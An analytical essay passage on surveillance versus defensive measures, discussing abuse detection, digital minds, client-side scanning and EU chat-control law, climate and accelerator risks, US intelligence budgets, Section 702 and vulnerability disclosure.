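Suppose a man controls his partner's money, reads her messages and keeps the only car key. A stronger front door makes her less safe, because it keeps out the neighbors and the police. A doorbell camera shows him when she leaves. Bostrom's freedom tags would record much of his abuse, but they would also record every other household.

Being able to leave helps a woman abused by her partner more than a lock does. Starting around 1970, many American states let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers compared states that changed their laws at different times and reported in 2006 that the change reduced domestic violence by about 30 percent and suicide among women by 8 to 16 percent. They argued that the power to leave also protects people who stay, because an abuser who can lose his partner has a reason to stop.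 The estimate for violence relies on two household surveys about a decade apart, so the exact figure is uncertain. Leaving also takes money and somewhere to go, so shelters matter as well as divorce law.

A small child can't leave an abusive home and depends on other adults to notice the abuse. Teachers and doctors see most children regularly for other reasons, and many countries require them to report signs of abuse. When Florida's schools closed in spring 2020, the state received about 27 percent fewer reports of maltreatment in March and April than economists had expected. This was probably because fewer people were in a position to see abuse, not because abuse had fallen by a quarter in a few weeks.

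Courts can also monitor someone once there is evidence against him, for example with an ankle tag that alerts the police if he approaches his former partner's home. None of these measures detects abuse that the victim tells nobody about and no outsider suspects. Almost every society accepts that some abuse will stay hidden because it regards a camera in every home as worse. It can accept this partly because each abuser can harm only a few people.

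### Animals on private premises

Animals cannot leave or complain, so enforcement depends on other people. In England and Wales, an inspector who reasonably believes that an animal is suffering may enter a barn to help it, but needs a warrant to enter a home. Someone who beats a dog at home is therefore most likely to be reported by neighbors, visitors or vets.

Businesses are easier to inspect because they need a license. Since 2018, England has required slaughterhouses to run cameras wherever there are live animals and to keep the footage for 90 days. This monitoring is continuous, but it covers a workplace people choose to work in.

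Inspection can still fail without whistleblowers. In 2007 an undercover investigator for the Humane Society of the United States filmed workers at a California slaughterhouse using forklifts and electric prods on cows too weak to stand. Government inspectors had been working at the plant. The footage became public in January 2008, and the next month the company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, then the largest meat recall in American history. Several farming states have passed laws against secret filming on farms, which remove one of the few alternatives to official surveillance, though federal courts have struck down some of them.

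Meat substitutes can reduce the number of animals at risk. If cheap plant-based or cultivated meat halved the number of pigs on farms, and farmers mistreated the same share of them as before, cruelty to pigs would halve without any new inspectors. Meat substitutes don't help pets, whose owners want the animal itself.

### Digital minds

A digital mind would be a computer program with experiences that matter morally, such as pain. Nobody knows whether any exist or ever will. If one existed, whoever ran it would have more power over it than any abuser has over a person. The operator could choose everything it perceived, erase its memory of an injury and then repeat the injury.

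The best-known argument that digital minds are possible comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbors exactly as the cells did, so she talks and acts as before. If experience depended on living cells, hers would fade or vanish during the process while she sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it more plausible that her experience continues. If it does, experience depends on how a system is organized, and a computer with the right organization would have it too. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it would be just as bad in a machine.

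Some philosophers and scientists reject a premise of this argument. John Searle objected that simulating a brain might produce no feeling, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nobody wet. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of causes and effects in a system, and it implies that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly. Chalmers also describes a replica of a brain, and today's language models are very different from one. They learn from human writing, so they would produce sentences about pain whether or not they felt any.

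In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long checked AI systems against features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They judged that no system at the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

The stakes could be large because programs are easy to copy and speed up. If somebody ran 1,000 copies of a suffering mind at 100 times human speed for one day, the copies would together experience 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance that the suffering is real might count it as nearly three years. Skeptics can reply that the 1 percent is invented, and that the same reasoning would justify a policy based on any imagined harm, if it were large enough. This is a good objection to banning AI systems on this basis, but a weaker one to inexpensive precautions.

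One easy precaution is to let AI models end abusive conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models this ability for persistently abusive conversations, while saying that it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. But Anthropic can remove the ability, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave it out.

Regulating a few suppliers could do more. Few companies make advanced chips or own the largest data centers, so governments could license and inspect their sites. Inspectors would need to know what customers were running, and structured transparency could in principle let them learn only that. But nobody can yet write a test for whether a program suffers. Staff who report mistreatment face the same problem.

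People could still secretly mistreat digital minds on private computers, and a single violation could involve many minds. A limit on unlicensed computing power would cap that number, much as storing toxic gas in smaller containers caps the size of a leak. Developers could also leave features that theories associate with consciousness out of programs that don't need them, so there would be fewer minds to mistreat.

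### Matching images of abuse

Making an image of child sexual abuse requires a child in somebody's power, so ways to escape and watchful adults matter here too. Copying or keeping the image is a separate crime that harms the child again, even though the child is not present. When two people trade such images, neither has a reason to block the transfer, so police rely heavily on companies that look for the images on their services.

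*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to detect child abuse images. Perceptual hashing turns a picture into a short fingerprint that stays the same if somebody resizes or re-saves the picture. Software compares the fingerprint with those of known abuse images, which organizations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) compile. The other method is to train a machine-learning model on examples. The model can recognize new images but is more likely to flag innocent ones.

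Both methods need access to the unencrypted picture. Many services scan files on their own servers, but they can't do this under end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Client-side scanning instead checks the picture on the user's phone, before encryption or after decryption.

Apple designed the most elaborate version, described in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021). Each iPhone would store a scrambled copy of the list of fingerprints. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, the phone would compute the photo's fingerprint and compare it with the list, using a cryptographic method that hid the result from the user. It would then attach a sealed "safety voucher" containing the fingerprint and a reduced copy of the photo. Apple could open the vouchers only for matching photos, and only when an account had enough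 matches. It planned to start with a threshold of 30, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).

The threshold relied on splitting a key into pieces. Two points determine a line, but lines of any slope can pass through a single point. Suppose the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each matching photo reveals one point on the line. Apple can then calculate the key from two matches but learns nothing about it from one. With a suitable curve instead of a line, Apple needs 30 points.

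The threshold greatly reduces false accusations. Suppose the software wrongly matches one innocent photo in a million, and a user has 100,000 photos. If a single match were enough, Apple would wrongly flag about one such user in ten. With a threshold of 30, this would practically never happen, provided the errors are independent. Apple claimed it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. Employees would check the matched photos before closing a flagged account and reporting the user to NCMEC.

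Apple also accepted that many violations would go undetected. The system would miss anyone who had 29 known images, had only new images, or turned off iCloud Photos. In this respect it resembled an immobilizer, which stops casual thieves much better than professionals.

### The dispute over scanning phones

*Bugs in our Pockets*, whose 14 signatories include Abelson and some of the inventors of modern cryptography, describes client-side scanning as bulk interception, which governments should treat like wiretapping. Antivirus software also examines private files, but it works for the device's owner, whereas client-side scanning works against the owner. It would also search things that people had never sent to anyone, if its operators chose to include them.

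Abelson and colleagues mainly fear that the list would expand. Only a policy decision would confine it to abuse images, and an EU resolution had already discussed access to encrypted data in connection with terrorism and organized crime. Users couldn't check the list because Apple scrambled it to stop offenders from learning its contents. Apple promised to use only fingerprints that child-safety organizations in at least two countries had supplied. That would have made secret additions harder, but a government could still have changed the rules by law, as Singapore did with its contact-tracing data.

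Critics also argue that criminals could evade the software or turn it against others. Soon after Apple's announcement, researchers extracted a version of its fingerprinting program and created different images with identical fingerprints. An attacker could try to frame an enemy by sending such images. Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork describes Apple's planned safeguard, a second, independent fingerprint check on its servers before any employee saw a photo. An attacker would have had to get past both checks and a human reviewer, so framing seems a weaker objection than the risk that scanning would expand.

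Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, defended client-side scanning in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). They think its privacy risks are probably manageable in most cases. They also dispute that the software works only against the user. It can block abuse images that strangers send, warn children before they share pictures of themselves, and keep victims' images from spreading. A police report is only one possible result of a match.

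Apple's history supports part of their argument. It postponed the iCloud scanning plan in September 2021 and later scrapped it, according to notes in *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. In 2023 it said that scanning for one kind of content would open the door to bulk surveillance. But it kept a separate feature that blurs sexual pictures in children's messages and warns the child, without reporting anything to Apple. This is defensive technology in the ordinary sense, because the child is a target and the child's phone provides the protection. It doesn't help when the child is too young to have a phone, or when the abuser is the one taking the pictures.

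### Where the European rules stand

EU privacy law normally forbids companies from examining private messages. In 2021 the EU created a temporary exemption for companies looking for child abuse, and in May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law. Under the proposal, a court or independent authority could order a service, even an encrypted one, to scan for up to 24 months for abuse images, or up to 12 months for adults grooming children, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude encrypted messages. Governments couldn't agree on the proposal. In October 2025 Denmark, which was then chairing the Council of national governments, proposed dropping compulsory scanning and permanently allowing voluntary scanning.

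The temporary exemption lapsed on April 3, 2026, after Parliament refused to extend it. Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. In July, 314 members voted to reject a new exemption and 276 to keep it, but rejection required an absolute majority of 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026).

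Parliament amended the exemption. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" also rule out scanning on the phone before encryption. Companies must have a person confirm any newly discovered material before they report it, and must publish their error rates. The Council accepted the amended text on July 23, with Hungary opposed. France consented so that reporting could resume, but called the exclusion very broad, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). The new exemption lasts until April 2028.

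Negotiators were still arguing about the permanent law in early December 2026. Parliament wanted compulsory scanning, limited to suspects. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reports that the Council and the Commission wanted to make permanent the voluntary scanning that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo carry out. The companies choose whether to scan, and their users have no say. According to a document leaked on December 1, Ireland, the Council's new chair, also proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. The negotiators planned to finish on December 8, but it was far from certain that they would.

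More than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter supporting Parliament's position that companies should scan only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. They compared scanning encrypted messages to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. They also wrote that nobody can reliably detect new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. If a service carried 100 million pictures a day, 1,000 of them new abuse images, a program that caught all 1,000 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would also flag about a million innocent pictures.

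That argument is much weaker against matching known images. The scientists consider this method less accurate and easier to evade than its makers claimed, but Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that compiles lists of abuse images, has dismissed such criticisms as misconceptions. His colleague Hannah Swirsky told TechRadar that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem. She has a point, because the police often identify suspects through scanning. The Council also wanted to avoid a fall in the number of images found, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

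The gap between April and July 2026 could help show how much the scanning achieves. If companies did stop scanning, investigators could count the reports they lost and, more usefully, the children they failed to find as a result.

Other measures would catch some offenders without reading private messages. The negotiators have largely agreed that a new EU center may search publicly accessible sites for abuse images, and hosting companies can delete them. Germany's Dunkelfeld project has offered confidential treatment since 2005 to people who are sexually attracted to children, although there is little evidence so far on how many crimes it prevents. None of these measures would uncover private collections. If the aim is to reduce the circulation of known images, scanning only those services that can already read their users' files may be enough, since it finds a good share of careless offenders.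 Even universal scanning would not find every child who is being abused now, because many abusers never send a picture to anyone.

### Small acts that add up

In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the planet heats up far more easily than ours does. Average temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C, instead of the 3 to 4.5°C that forecasters have typically expected by 2100 without a serious effort to cut emissions. No single driver or farmer does noticeable harm. Sea walls and heat-resistant crops would help somewhat, but they would not be enough against warming of that size.

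Surveillance of individuals would add little, because everyone already knows that people drive cars and heat their homes. People do these things because they benefit and the damage falls mostly on others, so Bostrom attributes the problem to incentives that ordinary people respond to. Governments have the same incentive, since a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and receives a small part of the benefit. A state that doesn't want to enforce a limit won't do so, however closely it can watch its citizens. Countries first have to agree on limits and then check each other's compliance.

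They can tolerate a good deal of cheating. Suppose emissions must fall by 80 percent and everybody who complies cuts their own by 90 percent. Then the people who comply need to account for

0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 89%

of emissions, and the other 11 percent can ignore the rules entirely. For the undefended pathogen in the earlier example, police could miss only 0.1 percent of attempts.

The protection of the ozone layer shows how this can work. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and insulating foam that destroy ozone. Relatively few factories made CFCs, and chemical companies developed substitutes, so governments didn't have to inspect individual refrigerators. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of the gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost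 no production. A year later, researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

The violation stayed hidden for about six years, which was tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly. A similar delay would be more dangerous in one version of Bostrom's story, in which greenhouse gases build up for years with little visible effect and then temperatures rise sharply. Governments would have to agree on limits based on the amount of gas in the air, before they saw any damage.

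Carbon dioxide is harder to control than CFCs because so many activities produce it, but most of it comes from coal, oil and gas that pass through a limited number of mines, wells and ports. A tax at those points raises the price of every later use without recording who burned the fuel. This approach would fail if people could do the damage at home with common materials. Governments could measure the total damage but not identify who caused it, and they would be tempted to look inside homes. A cheap, harmless substitute would be more useful than inspections.

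### Accidents nobody intended

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb's design, ordered further calculations. They indicated that this would not happen, and the first test in 1945 confirmed it. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, the calculations are wrong, and a particle accelerator creates a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself, destroying the planet.

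No police force can prevent an accelerator disaster by looking for bad intentions, because the physicists have none. They would also be working openly, in a laboratory that governments had paid for. Somebody has to examine the danger before the machine starts, and accelerator laboratories in the United States and Europe have commissioned such reviews. One of their main arguments is that the Moon has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays, often with more energy than an accelerator can produce.

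A review is only as reliable as its reasoning. Toby Ord and two colleagues, whose work Bostrom cites, pointed out in 2010 that the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the chance it calculates. Suppose physicists put the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that their argument is flawed, and one in 10,000 that the experiment is deadly if it is, the flaw alone contributes

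0.001 × 0.0001 = one in 10 million

which is 100 times the calculated risk. An independent second argument helps more than checking the arithmetic of the first. The reviewers should also include people whose careers don't depend on the experiment.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, wants reviewers to begin much earlier. He argues that Bostrom's urn makes invention look random, so societies wait for a dangerous technology to appear and then try to police it. He proposes mapping possible technologies and their dependencies so people could spot dangerous branches before reaching them. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can tell where a car is likely to fail without knowing every part. The comparison is limited because mechanics have seen thousands of broken cars, while nobody has seen a technology destroy a planet. Funders could still use a partial map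 to decide which experiments need a review, at little expense.

A review also needs somebody with the power to stop a project. Bostrom imagines that Oppenheimer's team had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years of study to be sure. Its leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead because they feared that Germany was building a bomb too. Preventing such an accident is then partly a problem of rivalry, and requires the same kind of agreement between states as limiting emissions does.

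If an experiment could destroy the planet, even one secret violation of the safety rules is intolerable. Few people have a reason to commit one, since they would die with everyone else. The main danger is a scientist who sincerely thinks the safety reviewers are wrong. A laboratory can't build a giant accelerator in secret, so a few funders and governments can stop that scientist without watching anyone else. If a comparable experiment ever becomes small enough to do on a workbench, funders and governments will have to control its materials, as scientists now propose for mirror bacteria, or rely on colleagues to report the plan in time.

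## Who pays for defense and who pays for surveillance

Even an effective defense is useless if nobody buys it in time. Critics of surveillance often claim that governments neglect broad protection, such as clean air and secure software, while spending freely on watching people. If so, a country could end up with something like Bostrom's Panopticon even where filters and patches would have provided enough protection for less money. In the United States, the evidence that the government neglects broad protection is stronger than the evidence that it spends freely on surveillance.

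### Why prevention is hard to sell

Suppose a $100 air filter prevents $300 of illness, but only $30 of that in the buyer's own household. Few people would buy one, although each purchase would leave the community $200 better off. Economists call protection a public good when it reaches everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and they expect private buyers to purchase too little of it. A door lock sells better because most of its benefit goes to the buyer.

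A government can get around this by taxing everybody and buying the filters. But the politician who does so has to raise the money this year, and the benefit is an epidemic that doesn't happen, perhaps under a successor. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion correcting programs that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated the danger. The doubters may have been partly right, since Italy and South Korea spent far less and also had few failures. Even specialists find it hard to tell whether prevention worked or was unnecessary.

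An intelligence agency provides intelligence every day to the officials who influence its budget, and it can use the same equipment for a new purpose next year. It also avoids much of the cost of surveillance because private companies have already collected the data for their own reasons. Bruce Schneier and the civil-liberties lawyer Cindy Cohn stress this in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026), noting that the FBI now also buys information about Americans from data brokers.

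Thinly spread benefits can't be the whole explanation. Military defense is a textbook public good, yet the Senate's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 provides $1.072 trillion, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Unlike clean indoor air, armies have visible enemies and suppliers that employ voters in many districts.

### What voters reward

The best evidence on the political incentive comes from floods and storms. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county results in American presidential elections with disaster damage and federal spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. As one would expect, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, and about $200 million a year on preparedness.

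Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. At that rate, a president who moved $100 million from relief to preparedness would prevent $1.5 billion in damage, but would probably lose votes. The estimate comes from a period when preparedness spending was tiny, so the easiest projects were still available and each additional dollar would presumably prevent less damage. Counties that sought preparedness grants may also have been better run, which could inflate the estimate. Nobody has a comparable estimate for engineered pathogens, which don't recur regularly in the same places the way floods do.

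Voters may overlook preparation rather than oppose it, since a reinforced culvert attracts less attention than a relief check. Living with danger doesn't seem to increase support for preparation much. In a later survey, Americans in places prone to wildfires or hurricanes were no more willing than others to back spending on it.

### The American record

Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $78.1 billion in fiscal 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*) and the separate Military Intelligence Program $30.9 billion (ExecutiveGov, *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*). The table compares the total with two defensive budgets.

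| Purpose | Amount | Fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| National and military intelligence | $109.0 billion | 2026 |
| Emergency vaccines, drugs and stockpiles | about $3.2 billion | 2024 |
| Civilian cyber agency | about $2.9 billion | 2025 |

The comparison exaggerates the gap. Intelligence money also pays for satellites, spies and analysts, and the government doesn't publish a breakdown. The 2013 budget that former contractor Edward Snowden leaked gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, about a fifth of the national program. The defensive total also leaves out the more than $6 billion a year that the National Institutes of Health spends through its infectious-disease institute, and companies buy most of their own computer security. Even with the institute's whole budget added, the defensive total would be less than an eighth of the intelligence total.

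Intelligence budgets sometimes shrink. They fell from $106.3 billion in 2024 to $101.1 billion in 2025, and for 2026 Congress gave the national program $3.8 billion less than requested. The agencies want $132 billion for 2027, but Congress had not settled that year's budgets by early December.

Pandemic preparedness has fared worse. In September 2021, after about 650,000 Americans had died of Covid, the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress never provided most of it. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million, mainly for bird flu vaccines, and then in August began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

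The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., justified those cancellations by arguing that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory viruses that mutate. He moved support to older methods that use whole killed viruses, so saving money doesn't explain the decision. He had a point about transmission, but a factory can switch an mRNA vaccine to a new virus by changing its genetic sequence, without growing the virus. This makes the vaccine faster to produce, which matters most against a new pathogen.

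The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns companies about software flaws and helps water utilities, hospitals and local governments protect their systems. The administration asked Congress to cut its 2026 budget by about $490 million, or 17 percent, and roughly a third of its staff left during 2025. Officials said the agency had strayed from its mission and censored speech. Even a defensive agency can lose support if part of the public suspects it of surveillance.

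Monitoring doesn't guarantee generous funding either. The sewage-testing program monitors viruses but gives officials no power over anybody, and by May 2026 it was running on leftover Covid money. A tool that officials can use daily for many purposes seems to get more funding than one reserved for rare emergencies, regardless of which counts as surveillance.

### The fight over Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the program's rules once a year, but no judge approves individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that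 message too, and the FBI can search for it using the American's name without a warrant.

Officials defend Section 702 by citing its many uses. They told CNN that it helps stop terrorist attacks, fentanyl smuggling and ransomware, according to *FISA* (Grayer, 2026). The government also says that over 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief relies on it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects to this breadth, saying in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) that a temporary counterterrorism power has spread to narcotics, cybersecurity and domestic surveillance.

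Schneier and Cohn argue that the security agencies have never published a full analysis of what mass surveillance costs and achieves, and that the successes they cite regularly do not withstand scrutiny. The strongest evidence for this concerns a different program, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2014 a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, found no case in which those records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. A narrower replacement cost about $100 million over four years and produced one significant new investigation. The NSA shut it down in 2019, which shows that agencies sometimes abandon surveillance that fails.

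The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged Section 702 valuable in 2023, though a majority wanted a court to approve searches of the collected data for Americans' communications. The board is independent of the agencies that use the program, but its judgment isn't a cost-benefit analysis. Before the FAA required secondary cockpit barriers, it estimated the dollar value of stopping a hijacking. Nobody has published a similar estimate for Section 702.

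Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, defends warrantless searches in KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). He argues that requiring a separate warrant to look at the messages would be a mistake because the agencies already hold them lawfully. Critics answer that searching a foreigner's mail for an American is a different act from collecting it. The FBI's record gives them reason to worry. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, published in a pseudonymous newsletter, reports that a 2022 court opinion counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including some on protesters and on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

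The FBI has since tightened its procedures, and in 2024 Congress wrote some of the new approval rules into law. By the FBI's count, searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, or from 478 to about 30 per working day, assuming 250 working days a year. A court could handle warrants for 30 searches a day, especially with an exception for emergencies. The harder objection to requiring warrants is that agents often search before they have the evidence a warrant requires.

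Section 702 has an expiry date, so its history is also evidence of whether sunset clauses restrain surveillance. In April 2026 the House defeated extensions of five years and of 18 months, and Congress passed two short ones. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) recounts how Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Section 702 lapsed on June 12. Democrats who had trusted earlier administrations with the power had remembered that later administrations inherit it.

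Collection continued after the lapse because the court had approved the year's rules in March, and the agencies can rely on that approval until March 17, 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and supporters hoped to renew the law before the new Congress arrived by attaching it to the annual defense bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, urged this because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms. By early December, lawmakers worried that the defense bill itself might fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

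### Flaws that an agency keeps secret

Intelligence agencies also break into devices by exploiting software flaws that nobody has fixed. An agency that finds one can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who installs the fix, or keep it secret and use it to spy. Keeping it secret also leaves the flaw in computers used by the public that funds the agency.

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for exploiting a flaw in Windows. According to press accounts, the agency used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that the tool had been stolen. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread, forcing English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Theft remains a danger. In spring 2026 Schneier relayed a Wired report about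 a leaked iPhone hacking tool that may have belonged to the US government.

Agencies have a real argument for secrecy. Reporting a flaw ends its use against hostile governments, and it protects nobody if no attacker would otherwise have found it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 such flaws and estimated that outsiders publicly discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile each year. Over five years, the chance that outsiders find a given flaw is then

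1 − 0.943^5 ≈ 25%

An agency might accept that risk for an obscure program that only its target uses. A one-in-four chance of exposing hundreds of millions of Windows users is much harder to defend, and that figure excludes the risk of theft. The 5.7 percent rate also predates AI models that search for flaws at low cost. If the rate rose to 30 percent a year, outsiders would find 83 percent of a stockpile within five years. Secret flaws would then lose their value to spies and endanger the public sooner, which strengthens the case for reporting them.

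The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that discovers an unknown flaw submits it to a board that includes the intelligence agencies and the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and what intelligence it provides. If they can't agree, they vote. They normally review each flaw they keep secret once a year.

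In 2023 the government reported 39 flaws through the process, including ten it had decided to keep secret in earlier reviews. It doesn't publish how many it still holds, so outsiders can't tell whether 39 is most of them. The NSA runs the board's secretariat, flaws that an agency obtains under a nondisclosure agreement can bypass the board, and the process rests on executive policy that a president can change without Congress. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency, but in 2016 the NSA merged that branch with its spying operations. CISA, the civilian agency with the clearest interest in getting flaws fixed, sits on the board, but its staff is shrinking.

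### Defenses that governments did pay for

Governments have paid for some broad defenses on a very large scale. Parliament resisted the expense of new sewers for London for years, until the hot summer of 1858, when the stench of sewage in the Thames drove members from rooms beside the river. Within weeks they passed a law that let London borrow £3 million for the work. Borrowing moved much of the cost onto later ratepayers, who would benefit from the sewers. When cholera returned in 1866, it struck hardest in a part of the East End that the sewers did not yet serve.

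Childhood vaccination has strong support for a similar reason. A measles outbreak that killed over 120 Americans between 1989 and 1991 helped persuade Congress to create a program that now buys about half of the country's childhood vaccines. Parents can also see that vaccines protect their own children, not just the public. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that routine vaccination will have prevented about 1.1 million deaths among children born between 1994 and 2023.

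Building codes add little to public spending because builders and buyers pay for compliance. A month after an earthquake wrecked schools in Long Beach in 1933, California passed a law requiring stronger school buildings. The National Institute of Building Sciences, a nonprofit, estimated in 2019 that modern codes save $11 for each $1 they add to construction costs.

As these examples show, governments do pay for defense when a disaster is recent, when the people paying can see what they get, or when the cost falls outside the budget. The United States likewise spent around $18 billion on developing and buying vaccines during Covid. But once the pandemic eased, it would not pay to prepare for the next one, which fits Healy and Malhotra's findings on relief and preparedness.

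A reasonable argument for spending more on surveillance is that one system can help against many threats. If a monitoring system costs $10 billion and helps against ten threats, while a separate defense against each costs $2 billion, the system costs half as much as the ten defenses combined. It may also help against a threat that nobody predicted. At Bostrom's hypothetical price of $140 a person, continuous monitoring of all 340 million Americans would cost about $48 billion a year, less than half of what the country already spends on intelligence.

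But that price leaves out the harm to the people whom officials watch, and to the innocent people they suspect by mistake. Many defenses also have more than one use. A software patch stops both criminals and spies, and a filter that slows the spread of an engineered virus may also reduce ordinary flu. Esvelt's stockpile of respirators would cost less than a third of one year of that monitoring. Respirators would not stop a bomb, so the comparison depends on which threats a country fears most.

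### Making somebody pay in advance

Governments can mandate security measures without funding them from the public budget. Europe's immobilizer rule made car buyers pay for protection that many would have skipped. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does something similar for connected devices. From December 2027, manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Since September 2026, they have also had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning of them. Before the law passed, dozens of security specialists warned that governments could use such reports for spying, so a defensive mandate also needs a rule on how agencies may use the information they receive.

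Mandates suit products with an identifiable maker and a known weakness. Liability is more flexible, because whoever would have to pay decides how to reduce the danger. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. He thinks this would give people a very broad incentive to secure computers and biological facilities. He also prefers to place liability close to where people use AI, partly because liable developers might check their customers' identities and monitor them.

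Suppose a water company has a 1 percent chance each year of a hack that would cost it $1 million and its neighbors $50 million. Protection against the hack costs $100,000 a year. If the company isn't liable for its neighbors' losses, protection saves it an average of only $10,000 a year, so the company doesn't buy it. If the company has to pay for all the harm, protection saves it an average of $510,000 a year, so it buys the protection. But if the company is worth only $5 million, it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is then $50,000 a year, which is less than the price of protection, so the company doesn't buy it.

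Strict liability would also punish victims. A hospital whose hijacked computers spread an attack like WannaCry would pay for damage that began with a flaw the NSA had kept secret, while American law largely shields the agency from lawsuits over such policy choices. A fairer rule would excuse owners who took reasonable precautions, such as installing a patch within a set time. Many of WannaCry's victims would still have been liable under that rule, because a patch had been available for two months.

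Compulsory insurance can solve the small-company problem. An insurer that might owe $51 million will charge at least $510,000 a year or insist on the protection. American nuclear operators must already carry $500 million of insurance for each site, and a shared industry fund of about $16 billion covers damage beyond that. However, insurers avoid the largest risks. After NotPetya, another 2017 attack that used EternalBlue, the drug company Merck had to sue insurers that called its $1.4 billion loss an act of war. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London began requiring cyber policies to exclude some attacks by states. An attack that killed 10 million people would cost about $100 trillion at the $10 million per life that American regulators often use. No insurer could pay that, so liability and insurance work best on the ordinary weaknesses that a catastrophic attacker might also exploit.

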